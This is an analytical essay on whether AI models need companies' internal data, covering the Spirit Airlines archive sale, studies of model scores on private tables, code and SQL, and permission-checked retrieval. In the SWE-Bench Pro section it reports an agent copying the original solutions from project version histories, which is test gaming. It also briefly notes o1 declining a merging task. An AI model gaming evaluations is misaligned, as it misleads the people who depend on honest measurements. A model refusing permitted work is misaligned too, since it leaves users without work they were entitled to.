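The flight attendants' union went to court to stop the sale, and 121 members of Congress criticised it. Google then agreed to stricter terms (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). The sale now excludes employees' medical records, alcohol and drug test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen jointly with the union, must review the data after identifying details are removed, and Google may not try to identify anyone in it. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and Judge Sean Lane approved the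 sale on 17 November, finding that the procedures for removing identities and preparing the data complied with the applicable data protection laws.

Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that a promise not to re-identify people is supposed to travel with the data, but that whenever someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset, somebody finds a way to re-identify the people in it. The quality of the scrubbing matters more here than the promise, because a thief is not bound by it. The bargaining also left people out, since a flight attendants' union had no obvious mandate to represent Spirit's accountants, or the suppliers and airports whose emails to Spirit are in the same archive.

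The price comes to about 1.7 cents a message. If an average email ran to 300 tokens and an average chat message to 20, the archive would hold roughly 40 billion tokens, and Google would be paying about $250 per million. An archive that size would be under 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text but close to the size of its whole post-training set. Those message lengths are assumptions, and removing quoted replies would shrink the total considerably. Still, the comparison fits the view of experts in Smalley's article, who expect the data to be useful for training agents to do professional tasks. Such an archive could show a piece of work from the first request through the arguments in the chat to the finished spreadsheet, which public web pages rarely do.

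The $10 million price is weak evidence of the archive's value. The runner-up, the AI hiring platform Mercor, bid $7.5 million, so at least two buyers thought the archive was worth millions. Google needed only to outbid Mercor and may have been willing to pay more. The price was still $10 million in November, after Google had given up the medical, disciplinary and identity records, which suggests those records added little to the archive's value for training. The bids and the unchanged price don't show that the data will improve a model, because Google bid before it could train on any of it.

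Spirit was also an unusual seller, because it had no future business to protect, no competitors left to worry about and no staff whose trust it needed to keep, and its creditors wanted money. A working company would have to weigh the same $10 million against exposing the secrets in its email and the reaction of the people who wrote it. For most large firms the money would not be worth it, so the archives that come up for sale are likely to be those of failed companies.

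## How much worse models do on internal data

Google and Mercor bid millions for Spirit's messages because they expected internal records to teach models something that public text does not. A more direct way to find out what models lack is to compare their scores on the same kind of task with public and private data. Few researchers can do this, because companies rarely let outsiders use their data. In the comparisons they have made, models scored lower on the private data, sometimes much lower.

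The largest drop was on tables from a customer of SAP, whose software many big firms use to run their accounts, orders and stock. In *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering*, Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues (2025) tested models on column type annotation, in which a model sees part of a table and picks a label for each column from a list, for example "Product Cost Collector". OpenAI's GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.91 on a public collection of sports tables and about 0.25 on the SAP customer's tables.

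The models in these experiments are old. Bodensohn and colleagues tested models that were current in February 2025, and the other study of private tables, which used a benchmark called Goby, tested even older ones. The experiments help explain why models fail on internal data, but their scores are not a reliable guide to how models perform in late 2026.

A gap between a public and a private score can have at least four causes:

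- Contamination: the model met the public test questions or their answers in training, so its public score is too high.
- Unfamiliar formats: the private data has a layout or notation that the model has rarely seen.
- Harder tasks: the work inside a company is more difficult than the version in the public test.
- Missing internal knowledge: the answer depends on a fact that exists only inside the organisation.

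What a hospital group should do about the gap depends on its cause. If contamination explains the whole gap, the private score was the accurate one and there is nothing to fix. Rearranging the input may fix a format problem, and splitting the work into steps may help with a hard task. Only missing knowledge requires the group's own records, either in the model's context or in its weights.

### Labelling the columns of a real SAP system

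With advice from SAP experts, Bodensohn and colleagues picked 100 widely used tables from the thousands in the customer's system. Each prompt contained three random rows of a table, the table and column names, a list of candidate labels and one worked example. They first gave the models 200 candidate labels, about as many as public benchmarks use, and then all 5,089 labels in the dataset. Finally, they scored the models on columns the customer had added to SAP's standard tables.

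| Model | Public sports tables | SAP tables, 200 labels | SAP tables, 5,089 labels | Customer's own columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

(The scores are F1 averaged over the labels, with common labels counting for more.)

Going from 200 labels to 5,089 changes only the number of options, so GPT-4o's further drop of 0.15 reflects task difficulty alone. The 11,991 different codes in the Taiwanese discharge summaries suggest that hospital coding is hard for the same reason. The last column adds the effect of missing knowledge, but isolates it less well because the models were also labelling different columns.

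Scores fall most from the sports tables to the SAP tables, but GPT-4o's 0.91 on the sports tables overstates how well it handles public tables. The labels in the public sets come directly from the column headers, so a model that can see the headers can nearly read off the answer. Researchers usually hide the headers for this reason. With the headers hidden, GPT-4o scored 0.57 on the sports tables and 0.04 on the SAP tables, which is still a very large gap.

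### Tables that look nothing like web tables

The SAP tables are much larger and emptier than the public ones. The median sports table has 21 columns and 32 rows, and 7% of the cells in that collection are empty. The median SAP table has 46 columns and 473,038 rows, and 43% of the cells are empty. Many of the column names are abbreviations, such as STCEG for a tax number, and many cells hold invoice numbers, material codes or dummy values like 00000. Tokenizers split this kind of text into more pieces than ordinary prose. The SAP data takes 0.47 tokens per byte, compared with 0.23 for Wikipedia, so a company pays about twice as much to feed a model its own tables as it would for the same number of bytes of Wikipedia text.

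To see how much the format matters, Bodensohn and colleagues gradually changed the SAP tables. Scores rose as they removed more columns at random. When they emptied cells but left the headers visible, scores hardly changed, even with every cell empty. The models had been labelling the columns almost entirely from the headers.

Asking about one column per request, while still showing the whole table, raised GPT-4o's score on the internal data from 0.27 (the same setup gave slightly different scores in different experiments) to 0.52. Its score on the sports tables stayed about the same at 0.89. The model, data and labels were unchanged, so about two fifths of the original gap came from making the model label dozens or hundreds of columns at once, and better prompting could remove that part. But running the whole dataset this way cost $53.85, compared with $4.37 for the ordinary method.

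### Matching payments to invoices

In a second experiment, Bodensohn and colleagues studied task difficulty without comparing against a public benchmark. Companies have to match each customer payment to the invoice it settles. Using a dataset of payments and invoices that follows the characteristics of real company data, they asked models whether a given payment settled a given invoice. They sampled 2,000 pairs, 790 of which were true matches.

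In the easiest version the reference number, amount and customer name all agreed, and every model scored at least 0.97. Then the researchers added complications:

| Version of the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| With typical errors | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| With payments split or combined | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
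| With invoices spread over several tables | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Contamination cannot explain these falls, because the data comes from the same source throughout. Missing knowledge cannot explain them either, because the prompt contains the information needed for the match. The first two complications make the task itself harder. The third is a change of format, storing the same invoices the way SAP's software stores them, and it caused a larger fall for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than the other two together.

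The models mostly erred by missing matches. On the split and combined payments, their precision stayed close to 1.00 while recall fell, so an accountant could trust the matches a model proposed but would have to find many others by hand. The models also depended heavily on names. Taking up to ten cents off the amount left GPT-4o's score at 0.97, but shortening a customer's name, for example from "Kim & Lee Technologies" to "KL Technologies", cut it to 0.57.

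Another task became harder simply because there was more data. Bodensohn and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, the only reasoning model in the study, to merge two companies' customer lists in one go. It got 64% of the cells right with 50 customers and 13% with 200. With 300 customers, it declined to do the task.

### A query language that models confuse with SQL

Text-to-SIGNAL is the study's best test for missing knowledge. SIGNAL is SAP's language for querying records of business processes. It resembles SQL, the standard language for databases, but differs in some details. SAP publishes the documentation, but SIGNAL has far fewer users than SQL and the web contains little about it.

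Bodensohn and colleagues took 200 plain-English requests, each paired with a correct SIGNAL query, from a dataset used at SAP. They ran each query that a model wrote and checked whether it returned the same result as the correct one. They tested each model with an instruction only, then with three example queries, and then with the examples and the SIGNAL documentation.

| Model | Instruction only | With examples | With examples and documentation |
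|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 27% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 23% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 29% | 35% |

The top-ranked systems on Spider and BIRD, two public tests of writing SQL, reached 87% and 76%. They were not plain models with a short prompt, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models tested on SIGNAL.

Examples helped every model, but adding the documentation helped only Llama and made the other three do worse than with the examples alone. An analysis of GPT-4o's errors suggests why. With the documentation in the prompt, 75 of its queries still had syntax errors. Fifty of these used column names after GROUP BY or ORDER BY, as SQL allows, where SIGNAL requires column numbers. Another 14 contained characters that SIGNAL does not accept, such as the asterisk in an SQL count. The prompt included explicit rules against such mistakes.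 GPT-4o also sometimes confused column names from the documentation's own examples with those in the request.

So the models' knowledge of SQL made SIGNAL harder for them to learn. A hospital group could have the same problem if its coding manual differs slightly from the national rules, because the national rules appear many times in the model's training data and the manual only once, in the prompt.

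BEAVER, a 2024 enterprise benchmark for writing ordinary SQL, is the most similar to this test. Bodensohn and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind each look at only one task and treat the data as the only difficulty.

### Goby, and whether public table scores come from memory

The gap on Goby was much smaller. Kayali, Wenz and colleagues built this benchmark for *Mind the Data Gap*, a paper presented in January 2025, using 1,187 tables and about four million rows of working data from an event promotion and marketing business. They used GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, again to label columns. F1 was 0.89 on VizNet, a public collection, and 0.71 on Goby. Precision fell from 91.2% to 77.1% and recall from 88.8% to 70.0%.

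Older models therefore lost 0.18 on Goby, while newer ones lost around 0.6 on SAP's tables. The two studies average their scores differently, so the comparison is rough, but the loss on Goby was probably smaller because its contents are not very private. Developers had written over a thousand small programs to collect event listings from web pages and other companies' services. The cells hold addresses, dates, phone numbers and web links, which any model has seen many times, whereas an SAP table looks strange even to most people. Only Goby's set of labels and the way the company combined the sources are its own.

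Kayali and colleagues closed most of the gap without training. They had a model arrange the labels into a hierarchy, with headings such as event, location and contact, and put the whole hierarchy in the prompt. The F1 score rose to 0.85. However, they counted an answer as correct if it shared a parent heading with the right label, so some of the improvement may come from marking that was looser than an exact match. Two other ways of using the hierarchy did worse. Having the model work down it one level at a time gave about 0.76, and using software to block any output outside it gave 0.66, below the starting point.

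The Goby researchers also asked whether contamination could explain the gap. Their evidence comes from Chorus, an earlier study by some of them, which tested a model on tables of the same kind as the public benchmarks but produced after the model's training. If the model had been recalling benchmark answers, its score should have dropped on the newer tables, but it barely changed. The Goby experiments did not include this control, and it covers only the tasks and models in Chorus, but it is still decent evidence that the gap on tables comes mainly from a change in the data. A change in data also hurt DoDuo, an earlier deep learning model for labelling columns, which lost at least 30% of its performance when trained on Wikipedia tables and tested on VizNet, although both sets are public.

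### Public code and startups' code

Contamination is a much more serious problem in tests of coding. For a long time the standard test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* calls the test increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, reports in *SWE-bench Pro* (2026) that OpenAI found leading models could reproduce the reference solutions from their training data.

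SWE-Bench Pro comes from Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and evaluations. An agent gets a codebase and a description of a bug or a missing feature, and has to change the code. It solves the task if tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe three sets of tasks:

- a public set of 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects
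- a held-out set of 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, which Scale keeps private
- a commercial set of 276 tasks from 18 codebases that Scale bought from startups

They chose open-source projects under strict copyleft licences such as the GPL because they expected developers to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. This assumption is plausible for some developers (the code in OLMo 2's training data came from permissively licensed projects), but outsiders cannot check it for closed models. Models are less likely to have trained on the startups' code, because crawlers could not reach it.

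Let the inflation gap be the score on a public set minus the score on a matched private set:

inflation gap = S_public − S_private

Each S is the percentage of tasks solved. "Matched" means the same kind of task, the same model and the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools, runs its commands and determines when it must stop. If everything else is equal, the gap measures how much the public test overstates the model's performance on private work.

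The commercial set is small, so chance matters. Scale publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score, and Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) explains that it comes from binomial statistics. The calculation treats every task as an independent draw from a large pool of similar tasks. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the autumn of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones, an inflation gap of 4.9 points. The margins of error are 3.0 points on the public score and 4.5 on the commercial one, which gives a margin of √(3.0² + 4.5²), or about 5.4 points, on the difference. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from about −0.5 to 10.3 points, so this result alone does not rule out a gap of zero.

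The table gives the same calculation for other models. The 2025 scores are from Deng and colleagues, who limited each public run to 50 turns and $2. The 2026 scores are from Scale's public ranking, in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, and its private ranking, which Morph copied on 14 September 2026.

| Model | Year of score | Public set | Commercial set | Inflation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
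| GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 ± 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 ± 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 ± 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 2025 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 ± 5.2 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 ± 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
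| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |

All ten models did worse on the startups' code, and for six of them the interval around the gap excludes zero. But the ten results are not independent, because all the models attempted the same two sets of tasks. If the startups' tasks are harder, or their code is more poorly documented, every model will show a gap even if contamination plays no part. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because tasks from the same project resemble each other, so 276 tasks from 18 startups provide less information than 276 unrelated tasks would. Deng and colleagues found that on some public projects every model solved under 10% of the tasks, while on others some models solved more than half.

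Scale has not released results on the held-out set. The held-out tasks come from open-source projects, like the public ones, but nobody outside Scale has seen them, so a model that did better on the public set would probably have trained on the published tasks.

### Harnesses, budgets and broken tasks

The harness and the budget can change a score more than private code does. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the public tasks with a limit of 50 turns, and 42.7% when Scale allowed 250 turns and removed the cost limit. Morph compares the 42.7% with the model's 9.1% on the commercial set, a gap of 33.6 points. With the 50-turn score, the gap is 8.5 points, so most of the larger gap comes from the extra budget.

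Scale also changed its harness, from SWE-Agent in the 2025 runs to mini-swe-agent for the four 2026 models in the table, on both the public and private sets. The table omits Gemini 3.1 Pro because Scale marks its public run as mini-swe-agent but not its private run, so the two runs behind its apparent 13.9-point gap differ in harness as well as code.

According to Morph, the newer harness, mini-swe-agent, let an agent search each project's full version history, which was included in the test environments, for the original programmers' solution. A user who tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 tasks reported that the model did this in 21% of them. The maintainers closed the report in March 2026, but Scale has not said which runs used the repaired version. Copying would raise a model's public score, and its commercial score too if the startups' environments contain their histories, so it could widen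 or narrow the gap between the two scores.

Many SWE-Bench Pro tasks are also flawed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of the benchmark after reviewing its tasks. A separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, partly because some tests require the exact class names the original programmers chose.

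OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are flawed and a model passes 80.3%, it must have passed flawed tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the set. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses, or the flaw may not have mattered. Others may be due to contamination, since a model that has seen the original solution can reproduce the class name the test requires. A model has no such memory of the commercial set, so flawed tasks would tend to widen the inflation gap.

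People had added a list of requirements to each task, and sometimes the names of the functions the tests would call. To check their tests, Deng and colleagues also ran the models with only the description of the problem. GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. Many of the additional failures may have been good code that used the wrong name. But a programmer who joins a company also has to learn which names and conventions its systems expect. Removing this information lowered the scores more than moving from public to private code did. The commercial tasks come with the same kind of notes, so the inflation gap leaves out most of what an agent would lose by not knowing a company's conventions.

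### Whether better models close the gap

One objection is that a model with enough general reasoning ability can handle an unfamiliar table or codebase without having trained on anything like it. Models have also improved a great deal since these experiments.

The code results support a good part of the objection. The best score on the commercial set rose from 17.8% in autumn 2025 to 51.5% a year later, and no model needed the startups' code in its training data to make that progress. But the gap between public and commercial scores has not clearly closed. It went from 4.9 points (Opus 4.1) to 4.8 (Opus 4.6) for Claude, and from 8.4 (GPT-5 at medium effort) to 15.7 (GPT-5.4) for OpenAI's models. As a share of the public score, it fell from 22% to 9% for Claude and from 36% to 27% for OpenAI's models. Because the margins of error are wide and the harness changed in between, the data are consistent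 with a gap that is shrinking slowly or not at all.

Since then the public test has stopped being informative. In September 2026 Scale released a revised public set of 642 rechecked tasks, with stricter rules that keep agents offline while they work. By October, according to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 5 had solved 99.4% of them, including all but one of the 51 hardest (98%), and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had both passed 99%. These scores show either very strong general ability or memorisation of tasks that had been public for a year, and the public set cannot distinguish the two. The commercial set could, but Morph's copy of the private ranking has no score for any of these three models. If Opus 5 solved 95% of the startups' tasks, the objection would be about right for code, whereas a score of 60% would mean a larger inflation gap than any in the table.

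A small gap seems more likely for code, because an agent working in a private codebase can find most of the relevant knowledge by opening files, running tests and reading error messages. The Text-to-SIGNAL result is probably out of date for a similar reason. The models had the documentation but used it poorly, and newer models should be better at using long documents. The drops in performance on wide tables and large customer lists may have shrunk too.

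The result for columns that a customer had added to its own database is the least likely to have changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.15 on them, so some were guessable, and a better model would guess more. But companies often leave such columns undocumented, and some also use SAP's standard columns for unofficial purposes, so a well-informed guess can be wrong. The most useful thing a model can do then is recognise that it lacks the information and ask, though this works only if somebody at the company still remembers what the column is for. Scale's HiL-Bench tests whether agents recognise gaps in their information and ask about them, and the best model scored 79.7% in October 2026.

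## Giving the model internal knowledge at run time

Sometimes nobody at the company remembers what a column is for, but more often the answer is in a manual, a wiki page or a query that an analyst wrote last year. Staff can put that text into the model's context without training the model on it.

The simplest way is to paste the whole document into the prompt, which works if the document fits and somebody knows which one to paste. With retrieval, software finds the relevant passages. An agent can also run queries on internal databases, look at the results and search again. OpenAI's data agent, released in September 2026, works like this. *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* (Kerner, 2026) reports that it draws on Slack, dashboards, data warehouses and file storage without requiring a company to move everything into one place. Its queries follow the company's existing table, row and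 column permissions (李, *OpenAI推出数据智能体*). More than 3,500 people at OpenAI had used an internal version, but the company published no accuracy figure.

### One search, with the permission check

Suppose a coder at one hospital in the group asks an assistant how to code a diagnosis that doctors suspected but never confirmed. The assistant's index covers the coding manual, old letters from every hospital, and psychiatric letters that only a few people may open. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, the documentation for a commercial search service, describes how to handle such a request.

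Part of the work happens in advance. When software builds the index, it stores with each document a list of the users and groups who may read it. If it cuts the document into passages, it has to copy that list to every passage. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The assistant sends the question to the search service, with its own credentials and a token that identifies the coder.
2. The service checks that the assistant may use the index at all.
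3. It reads the coder's identity from the token and asks the company's directory which groups the coder belongs to.
4. It builds a filter from these identities and adds it to the search. A document passes if its list contains the coder or any of the coder's groups.
5. The service returns the best matches among the documents that pass.
6. The assistant adds those passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer.

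The model never receives the psychiatric letters, so no prompt can extract them from it. If the directory does not respond, the service returns an error instead of results. If the assistant forgets to send the coder's token, the service returns only documents that are open to everyone. Two preview versions from 2025 returned every document in that case, so a programmer's oversight could have exposed the whole index. Microsoft changed this in November 2025.

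The permission lists in the index are copies and can become outdated. Microsoft warns that a permission change in the source system affects search results only after the next synchronisation. Somebody has to start the refresh explicitly for permissions that a file inherits from its folder or site in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. A letter may therefore remain findable for a while after an administrator restricts access to it.

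Some systems search everything and then remove the passages that the user is not allowed to see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the easiest design to build and the weakest, because the system has already retrieved the forbidden passages and only one filter keeps them from reaching the model. It recommends separate stores for the most sensitive material, although these lead to duplicate documents and more work to merge results.

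Fixed rules have performed better in measurements than filters that guess. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, reports that permissions enforced by the database cut leaks between customers from about two in 1,000 queries (0.2%) to none. With only 1,000 queries, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Filters meant to recognise confidential requests caught only 74% of them when users left out the name of the project. Fixed rules can also fail, because they depend on correct labels.

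Databases need finer access checks than documents do. If a manager asks how many patients a ward readmitted in March, software must work out which ward, records and fields the question involves. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends checking access to each of these separately, outside the model and before the query runs. If the manager may see only some of the records, the system can refuse, ask for a narrower question, or answer in part and explain what it left out. Without that explanation, the manager could mistake a count for one hospital for a count for the whole hospital group.

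### EntSQL: lacking a rule, finding it and applying it

A model may be unable to use the internal data it has permission to read. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in June, tests this with 1,066 questions from one enterprise's logs, covering finance, treasury, human resources, business management and union affairs. Experts wrote a correct SQL query for each question and identified the business rules it depends on, such as how the company defines a metric or which units belong in a report. They also compiled a longer document containing those rules. The researchers then anonymised everything and translated it from Chinese into English. 96% of the questions could not be answered from their wording and the schema (the list of tables and columns) alone.

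They tested seven models and one agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, under three conditions. An answer counted as correct only if its query returned the same result as the experts' query.

| System | Question and schema | With the full document | With the relevant rule picked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (agent) | 6.8% | 15.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.9% | 11.6% | 17.6% |
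| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 13.3% | 15.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 5.5% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.8% | 11.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 5.7% | 12.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7% | 9.9% | 12.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.8% | 8.3% | 10.6% |

The documents average about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, so they fit easily into any of these models' contexts. Every system still did better when given only the rule than when given the whole document containing it.

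Liao and colleagues also gave 212 of the questions to human experts, under the same three conditions:

| | Question and schema | With the full document | With the relevant rule picked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 71 right (33.5%) | 98 right (46.2%) | 178 right (84.0%) |
| Claude Code | 13 right (6.1%) | 31 right (14.6%) | 43 right (20.3%) |

The experts answered 27 more questions correctly when they had the document, and another 80 when someone also found the relevant rule for them, which left 34 wrong. So their main difficulty was finding the rule. The agent answered 18 more correctly with the document and another 12 when it was also given the rule, but it still got 169 wrong. Its main difficulty was turning the rule into a correct query, which the experts could do on at least 135 questions where the agent failed.

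Background knowledge probably explains some of that difference. The experts got a third of the questions right without any rule, so they may have filled gaps in the written rules from experience.

An analysis of 982 failures by Qwen 3.6 Max points to the same weakness in application. The main error in 54.6% of them was a wrong filter, such as a missing condition or an incorrect code value. Another 14.4% covered the wrong period, unit or set of records.

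The eight systems averaged 0.1% on the finance questions, which make up a third of the benchmark, even with the rule supplied. The average was just as low in Chinese. Without the finance questions, Claude Code's best score would be about 32%. The systems failed almost every finance question, including the short ones, so the marking may require an output convention that the rules leave out. Liao and colleagues attribute the failures to complex calculations, which may also be true.

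### What newer models change

Nobody appears to have published EntSQL scores for newer models. The closest check is Google's *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which simulated seven companies day by day. The software generated orders, policy changes and database upgrades, the memos these events would produce, and then 256 questions about the results.

| What the model had | Gemma 4 26B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
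|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 33.3% | 41.9% | 54.6% |
| Schema and one retrieved document | 42.3% | 56.2% | 71.2% |
| Agent with search tools | 54.6% | 76.6% | 86.6% |
| Agent with raw files | 47.1% | 77.7% | 88.8% |

Over half of Opus 5.5's remaining failures with raw files had the right numbers in the wrong layout, and counting those as correct raises its score to 94%.

These scores do not mean that Opus 5.5 would do nearly as well on EntSQL. Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, got 42.3% on the simulated companies with one retrieved document, about three times Opus 4.6's score on EntSQL with the right document supplied. The simulated companies' rules must be easier to apply, partly because 93% of their documents include fragments of ready-made SQL, which real policy memos rarely contain.

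Opus 5.5 also failed in a way that would be hard to notice in practice. One question asked for the number of Bronze loyalty members as of 21 August. The company had changed members' tiers on 26 August, and the old tiers were recorded only in a history table. In all 12 runs, Opus counted the current tiers and reported 880 members instead of the correct 826. It had seen the history table in two of those runs.

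*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a benchmark of scattered business data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 35 points higher than o3, a model from early 2025. More than 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining errors came from misreading what the data meant, such as using the wrong table or metric. When the researchers had it write itself a short set of notes from 12 sample questions, its accuracy on new questions rose by 19 points. The notes took under three minutes to produce and cost $1.09. A far longer set, 162 kilobytes on the databases' structure, lowered accuracy slightly.

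### LinkedIn's assistant and the value of old queries

LinkedIn has run an internal query assistant since July 2024. The company's data lake holds millions of tables, many of them overlapping or out of date. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the assistant chooses among them. It starts from the tables that the employee's colleagues use, retrieves 20 candidates, and has a model rank them and keep seven. It then writes a query and has the database validate it without running it. If validation fails, the assistant tries to repair the query, at most twice. The assistant has no access to the data itself, so employees copy the query into their own editor and run it there, where the database's ordinary permissions still apply.

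Experts from ten product areas rated the answers to 124 test questions. They judged 53% correct or close to correct, and 77% at least good enough to identify the right tables and most of the columns. This standard is more generous than EntSQL's, since a query with a wrong date range could still count as close. The most common fault was again a wrong filter (24%), while only 4% of answers joined tables incorrectly.

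Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the assistant's context to see what mattered. In these tests GPT-4o both wrote the queries and judged them. With schemas only, 9% of answers were correct or close. With table descriptions, groupings of related tables and example queries, 49% were. Removing only the example queries cut this to 24%. Adding explanations of company jargon and product areas lowered the 49% to 42%, perhaps because some of them were irrelevant to the question. The full system, which also uses data on popular tables and common joins, scored 48%. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o in all of these tests.

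Example queries contain decisions that people made but never documented. In *Analytics Agent Bench*, Sikaria (2026) describes a company's test of an agent on its own sales data. When asked how much potential business a conference had influenced, the agent gave a figure 4.4 times too high. It had counted accounts more than once and included deals that began before the event and people who registered but never came. The marketing staff all knew not to do this, but the tables contained none of these rules.

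On 107 real questions, the agent scored 32% with table definitions and at most 44% with documentation or hand-built descriptions of the data. It scored 83% with metric definitions that software extracted from analysts' past queries. Sikaria's team built the best-scoring system, so the test is not neutral. The questions also came from dashboards and analysts, so the query log probably contained queries similar to some of the answers, though this is also true of everyday questions.

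Amazon researchers got a smaller gain on harder material. In *Beyond the Harness*, Gwimm and Eisenach (2026) condensed past queries into reference cards for each table, leaving out the query being tested. On 102 internal queries that they could run, the cards raised the number Claude Sonnet 4.6 got right from 26 to 34. Improving the prompt and tools instead raised it only to 28. About a third of the answers were correct, which is still far too few for a finance department to use them unchecked.

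### Does context make tuning unnecessary?

One argument for relying on context is control. Letters in an index can still be deleted and are subject to permission checks, and nothing enters the model's weights, although the vendor of a hosted model still receives the passages. Context is also easier to correct, because when a company redefines a metric, someone can edit a sentence, whereas a tuned model needs new training. Patel and colleagues make this point but add that stored notes also go stale, and that changing one definition can invalidate others without anyone noticing.

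Digests weaken the argument about control. A reference card condensed from everyone's past queries can reveal something about a table that the reader is not allowed to open, and deleting one of those queries does not change the card. An organisation that uses digests would have to give each one the strictest permissions of its sources and rebuild it whenever a source is deleted. This is tedious but takes far fewer resources than retraining a model.

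Sikaria's result undercuts the usual argument for tuning, that much of what staff know was never documented and so cannot be retrieved. The finished work from which a model would learn such conventions in training can often go into the context instead. The case for tuning is stronger where the skill consists of thousands of small judgements that a few old letters cannot cover, as in hospital coding. Dai and colleagues' model was tuned on about 100,000 letters. Whether a strong current model with well-chosen examples would match it is unknown without a test on the same letters.

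Another reason to tune a model is to correct habits it learned from public data. In the Text-to-SIGNAL test, GPT-4o kept writing ordinary SQL despite explicit rules against it. Newer models follow instructions better, so this reason has probably weakened most for the strongest models. It still applies to small models, which some organisations have to use.

*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, a text-to-SQL system at Oracle that an engineer spent four months building for an internal customer. The system had to run on ordinary processors rather than graphics chips, answer 90% of questions within 15 seconds, and write Oracle's dialect of SQL. The engineer shipped Ministral 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, and a trained adapter. Six of 100 production queries failed to compile, below the limit of ten.

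When the researchers gave AI agents the same job, six of eight attempts missed at least one target. The attempt with the best scores on public benchmarks had 13 failures on the production queries. Anyone who tunes a model on public questions in the right dialect, as these agents did, should therefore test it on the customer's own queries before relying on it.

Large open-weight models leave organisations with much less reason to tune. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which an organisation with enough hardware could run offline, scored 77.7% on the simulated companies, against 88.8% for Opus 5.5. In Sikaria's test, an open-weight model that began eight points behind finished ahead once both models were given past queries. The weights of the strongest closed models are private, so an organisation that insists on tuning may have to start from a weaker model.

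Cost per query favours tuning when the same narrow task recurs all day. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Opus 5.5 with search tools read about 88,000 tokens per question, while Dai and colleagues' tuned model read at most 2,048 per letter. If a coding agent read as much for each letter as Opus did for each question, it would process over 40 times as much text, on a more expensive model. The difference in cost hardly matters for a question an analyst asks once a month. A single retrieved document added at most 1,500 tokens and raised accuracy by 9 to 17 points, so some context is usually affordable even with a tuned model.

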